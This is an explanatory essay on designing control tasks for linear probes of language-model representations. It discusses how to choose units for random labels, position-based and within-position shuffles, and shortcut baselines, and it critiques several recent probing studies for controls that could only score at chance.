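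Pagani and colleagues take the second result to confirm that their probes are selective. But they describe the random labels as drawn uniformly, not as fixed for each frequency. If every example gets its own random label, we should not expect any probe to save space, however much it can memorise, because the online code always tests it on examples before training on them. The result is a useful check that no labels leaked from one portion to the next, but a probe with a million hidden units would also have passed. To test memorisation, they could have given each frequency a fixed random label, so that a probe could learn it from one wave and apply it to another.

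## Control tasks where labels do not belong to words

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because words recur, so a memorised label is useful in new sentences. Belinkov points out that control tasks therefore suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to those of whole sentences. Most sentences, steps in a chain of reasoning and questions about an image occur only once in a dataset. Anyone who probes for their properties has to decide what should replace the word type in the control task.

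### Choosing the unit

The choice of what to label randomly depends on what the probe could memorise instead of reading the property from the vector. Suppose a probe predicts from a sentence's vector whether the sentence is about the past. The sentences don't recur, but their verbs do, so the probe could memorise that "went" usually means the past and "goes" usually doesn't. A control task for this probe would give each verb form a random label and apply it to every sentence with that form as its main verb.

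Let g(x) be the unit that an example x belongs to, such as its verb form. The control label is C(g(x)), where C assigns each unit one random label. In the original control task, g(x) is the word type. A suitable unit has to help predict the real label, or memorising units would not be a shortcut on the real task. The same units also have to recur in the held-out data, or memorising them would not help on the control task.

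The earlier formula for the highest expected control accuracy, 1 − ue, still holds if u is the share of held-out examples whose unit is new. If every unit is new, u is 1 and the maximum falls to 1 − e, the accuracy of guessing.

A control task can also keep the real labels and shuffle them among examples of the same unit. If 60 of 100 sentences with "read" are about the past, 60 still have that label after the shuffle, but not the same 60. The verb is as useful for predicting the label as before, but nothing else in the sentence helps. The control score then shows how well a probe could do the real task using only the unit, whereas random labels for each unit show how well a probe can memorise the units.

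One can test whether a suspected shortcut matters by training a classifier on that shortcut alone. *Refit the Probe* did this for small networks that read strings of two types of bracket. The probe had to identify the type of the innermost open bracket, at positions where that bracket had opened at least eight tokens earlier. Classifiers given only the current token or only the position did no better than guessing, with accuracies of 49.6 and 49.9 per cent respectively. But a classifier given the number of brackets of each kind so far reached 75.5 per cent.

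The study then built a test set in which strings with different answers had the same counts and the same last four tokens, so that predictions from these clues alone would be exactly 50 per cent accurate. A probe on the third of four layers was still 96.1 per cent accurate on this set for a transformer trained to predict bracket types, but 54.3 per cent accurate for one trained to predict only how many brackets were open. Random labels would have been a poor test for this shortcut, because a probe can learn a general link between counts and answers without memorising anything.

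### Positions in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* recorded the model's vector at every token of such chains for 25 tasks. It then prompted the model to answer the same question directly, but replaced the last vector of this prompt with one of the recorded vectors. It labeled the recorded vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. The paper trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

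On average, 17 per cent of the vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and 28 per cent of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were recovering. Early positions in the chain recover more often than late ones, so a probe could do better than chance just by detecting a vector's position. The control task therefore assigns labels by position. The data were split by question, so no chain was in both the training and the test data. But position 20 occurs in nearly every chain, so a label memorised for it is still useful on new questions.

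The study used both kinds of control. The origin control gives each position a fixed random label, recovering or failed, while keeping the overall share of recovering vectors about the same. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, so each position keeps its real success rate.

The scores in the table are AUROC rather than accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Selectivity is the difference between two such scores.

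| Task and model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 tasks, Llama | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Average of 25 tasks, Qwen | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |
| Multistep arithmetic, Llama | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.699 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects, Qwen | 0.802 | 0.711 | 0.532 |
| Causal judgement, Qwen | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.482 |

The two controls have very different ceilings. In the origin control, the position determines the label completely, so a probe that memorised every position would score close to 1. In the within-position control, even identifying the position perfectly may not help much. Suppose that 25 per cent of the vectors in the first half of each chain are recovering and 10 per cent in the second half. A probe that perfectly identified which half each vector came from, but nothing else, would score only 0.63.

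The averages of 0.615 and 0.599 therefore mean that a linear probe is fairly bad at memorising arbitrary labels for up to 400 positions. But it may still use position on the real task, where the success rate falls along the chain. It may follow that trend easily, just as it can give "pond", "lake" and "sea" the same tag but struggles to give them unrelated ones. The within-position control covers this case because it leaves the trend in place.

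The study points out that its probe scores 0.88 on the arithmetic task even though Llama answers only 0.4 per cent of the questions correctly without a chain of thought. But the within-position control scores 0.70, so a probe can get about half of the way from chance to 0.88 using position alone. Position explains much less on most other tasks. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model against the within-position control, and for all but one, causal judgement on Qwen, against the origin control.

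Neither control accounts for differences between questions. If some questions are easy, their vectors may be recovering at most positions, and a probe that recognises easy questions would do well on new questions too. Shuffling labels between questions breaks the link between a question's difficulty and its labels, so whatever the probe gains by recognising easy questions counts towards selectivity. Shuffling labels within each question would instead preserve the question's share of recovering vectors and show how well a probe can do from difficulty alone.

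The probe could also use the words in the chain as a shortcut. For example, vectors at the token that states the answer may be recovering more often than those at "the". Hewitt and Liang's original control would show how well the probe can memorise such differences.

The within-position control is also less random near the end of long chains. If only one chain in a test group reaches position 380, there is no other label to shuffle with, so the chain keeps its real label at that position.

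### Shuffling whole sequences of labels

*Refit the Probe* also had to account for position, but in a simpler setting. It trained small networks on three tasks in which the correct label can change at every token. In the parity task, the label is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each token rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the label is which of the six possible orders results. In the bracket task, the label is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10.

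For the control, the study moved complete lists of labels from one sequence to another, keeping the labels in order. The sequences all had the same length, so any list fitted any sequence. This is equivalent to shuffling the labels at each position across sequences, using the same rearrangement for every position.

In the bracket task, a token's position reveals a lot about its label. Each bracket raises or lowers the number of open brackets by one, so this number is odd after an odd number of tokens and even after an even number. Every bracket has also closed by the end. The table compares the accuracy of guessing among equally likely labels with the accuracy of always giving the most common label at each position.

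| Task | Equal guessing | Most common label at each position | Control probes (range of averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% |
| Permutations | 16.7% | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% |
| Brackets | 9.1% | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% |

The probes for the real labels were almost perfect on parity and brackets. Their lowest accuracy was 93.8 per cent, for permutations in a transformer. Position alone can't explain these scores. If the study had shuffled the bracket labels without regard to position, the control accuracy would probably have been lower, and selectivity would have included whatever accuracy the probe gained from position.

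Moving complete lists also preserves the relation between neighbouring labels. Neighbouring vectors in a sequence tend to be similar, so a probe's correct answers and mistakes often come in runs. A control with similar runs shows more realistically how much the probe's score varies by chance. The chain-of-thought study shuffled each position separately, which breaks up these runs. However, its chains differed in length, so they could not simply have exchanged their labels.

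But the bracket control doesn't measure memorisation. The study put each sequence entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so labels memorised in training don't help in the test, and no probe can be expected to do better than 24.2 per cent. The control results are the right baseline for position, but they don't show how much the probes can memorise.

### A separate random label for each question

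Belinkov's formal definition of selectivity refers only to a dataset with randomised labels, although the surrounding text explains that the labels test memorisation of word types. A reader who saw only the definition could take a control task to be any task with random labels. Some recent studies use the term in this looser sense, with labels that a probe cannot reuse.

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied five versions of a model that answers questions about images. Before answering, the model produces several vectors meant to hold visual details and feeds them back to itself as input. The researchers used linear probes to predict the correct letter, A to D, for 191 multiple-choice questions. One probe used the vector from which the model produces its answer, and another used the vector that it feeds back.

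For the control, Zhang and colleagues assigned each question a fixed random letter and trained the probes again. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the questions into five groups and testing each group with a probe trained on the other four. No question was in both the training and the test data, so u was 1 and the expected control accuracy was 25 per cent for any probe.

Each probe had about 153 training questions and 2,048 numbers per vector, so it could in principle fit any assignment of letters to the training questions. This did not affect its expected accuracy on new questions. With this split, a control score above chance could come only from luck or an error in the procedure, although Zhang and colleagues write that it would come from the probe's capacity.

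For the vector that produces the answer, the paper reports a selectivity above 25 points in all five versions and concludes that the result is not an artefact of the probe. But when the control accuracy is 25 per cent by design, selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus 25 points, plus some noise.

Even as a measure of chance, 25 per cent is too low. The correct letters were A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so always answering A would be right 37.2 per cent of the time. Shuffling the real letters among the questions would have preserved these shares. The probes on the answer vector beat 37.2 per cent by 11.5 to 31.9 points. The probes on the fed-back vector did worse than always answering A in four of the five versions, which supports the paper's claim that this vector contains little information about the answer.

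The fifth version's accuracy is hard to reconcile with the reported selectivities. Its fed-back vector gave an accuracy of 41.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report a selectivity below 10 points for every version, so the control probe must have scored more than 31.9 per cent. The standard error for guessing on 191 questions is 3.1 points, so a score that high would be unusual but possible. The paper gives no control accuracies that would settle this.

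A more informative baseline in the paper is a probe on the average vector of the question's words, recorded before the model produced any of its extra vectors. Its accuracy ranged from 43.9 to 62.2 per cent. In the version where it reached 62.2 per cent, the probe on the answer vector reached 64.9 per cent. Most of what the probe found at the answer was therefore already available in the question's vectors, which a control with 25 per cent accuracy could not have shown.

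In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) also trained probes on random labels. They gave 16 language models a question with five documents and trained a linear probe to predict whether the documents were sufficient to answer it, insufficient, or contradictory. The probes' accuracy ranged from 69 to 91 per cent. With random labels it averaged 33.2 per cent, with a spread of 1.3 points.

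Each of the 2,391 questions appeared with three sets of documents, one for each label, and all three were on the same side of the train-test split. Random labels learned in training therefore could not help on the test data, whether they were assigned to single examples or to questions. Both the result and its spread match what we would expect from guessing among three labels, which has a standard error of 1.2 points on the 1,435 test examples.

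Random labels also can't reveal a pattern that the researchers introduced when they built the dataset. Huq and colleagues made contradictory examples by adding a copy of the correct document with a different answer. No other kind of example contained such a near-duplicate by design, so a probe could identify the contradictory examples by their repetition, without any information about the contradiction. A classifier based on word frequencies scored only 35.6 per cent, which suggests that word choice alone isn't enough to predict the labels reliably, but word frequencies are a poor way to detect that two documents are nearly the same. Adding examples with two near-identical documents that agree on the answer could test whether the probe relies on repetition.

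The probes also reached 84 to 92 per cent accuracy on RAGTruth, a separate dataset, without further training. This makes it less likely that they rely only on quirks of the original data. They may still do so for contradictions, unless RAGTruth also separates repetition from disagreement.

### What such a control can still detect

A control that should score at chance can reveal mistakes. If the same example is accidentally in both the training and the test data, the probe can memorise its random label, and the control score rises. A control score well above chance is therefore a warning that the score on the real task may also be too high.

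The control can also show how much choosing the best result on the test data inflates accuracy. Suppose a researcher tests probes on 32 layers with 191 four-choice questions and reports only the highest accuracy. If the layers' scores varied independently around 25 per cent, the highest would average about 31 per cent, even with random labels. The control would show this if the researcher also reported only its best layer. Huq and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer on a separate set of questions.

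Shuffling the real labels instead of drawing new ones also gives the right baseline when some labels are more common than others. None of these uses needs the term "selectivity", and reporting the score as a chance baseline would be clearer.

### Training and test words that do not overlap

Some researchers leave out the control task because no word appears in both their training and test data. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, did this in a study of why language models are bad at counting letters. They trained linear probes to predict how often a particular letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". They argue that a probe that had memorised the training words would do no better than chance on the test words.

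Memorising whole words would not help the probe here, so a control task based on word types would be uninformative. But different words can share smaller units that the probe could memorise.

Suppose a model splits "kindness" into the tokens "kind" and "ness", and "darkness" into "dark" and "ness". "Kindness" could be in the training data and "darkness" in the test data. In one of their settings, Datta and colleagues used the vector of a word's last token, which is "ness" for both words. A probe that had memorised two s's for "ness" would get "darkness" right, even if the vector only identified the token and held no other information about its spelling.

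Datta and colleagues also ran a version in which the probe counted letters in single tokens, and there they kept the tokens in training and testing apart. That version is the stronger test of whether the vectors contain spelling. For whole words, we can construct a control from the tokens. The real letter count of a word is the sum of the counts in its tokens, so the control would give each token a fixed random count and label each word with the sum:

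| Word | Real number of s's | Random counts | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| kindness | 0 + 2 = 2 | kind 0, ness 1 | 1 |
| darkness | 0 + 2 = 2 | dark 2, ness 1 | 3 |

The training and test sets can contain different words, because tokens such as "ness" appear in both and keep the same random count. If a probe predicted the sums of these random counts almost as well as the real counts, much of its accuracy could come from memorising tokens.

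Related words cause a similar problem. "Banana" and "bananas" are different word types, but both contain three a's and probably have similar vectors. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe can reuse what it has memorised. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would prevent this.

Word length is a shortcut that requires no memorisation at all. Datta and colleagues included equally many words for each count, up to 1,000, but words with three e's are usually longer than words with one. If each letter of an n-letter word were an e with probability q, independently of the others, the odds of three e's rather than one would be

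((n − 1)(n − 2) / 6) · (q / (1 − q))²

The first factor is 2 for a five-letter word and 18.3 for a twelve-letter word, so the odds are about nine times as high for the longer word, whatever the value of q. Choosing equally many words for each count doesn't change this ratio. A probe that could read only a word's length from its vector would therefore do better than chance on new words. A classifier trained on length alone would reveal this, but a split by word or random labels would not. Matching the lengths across counts would make length uninformative.
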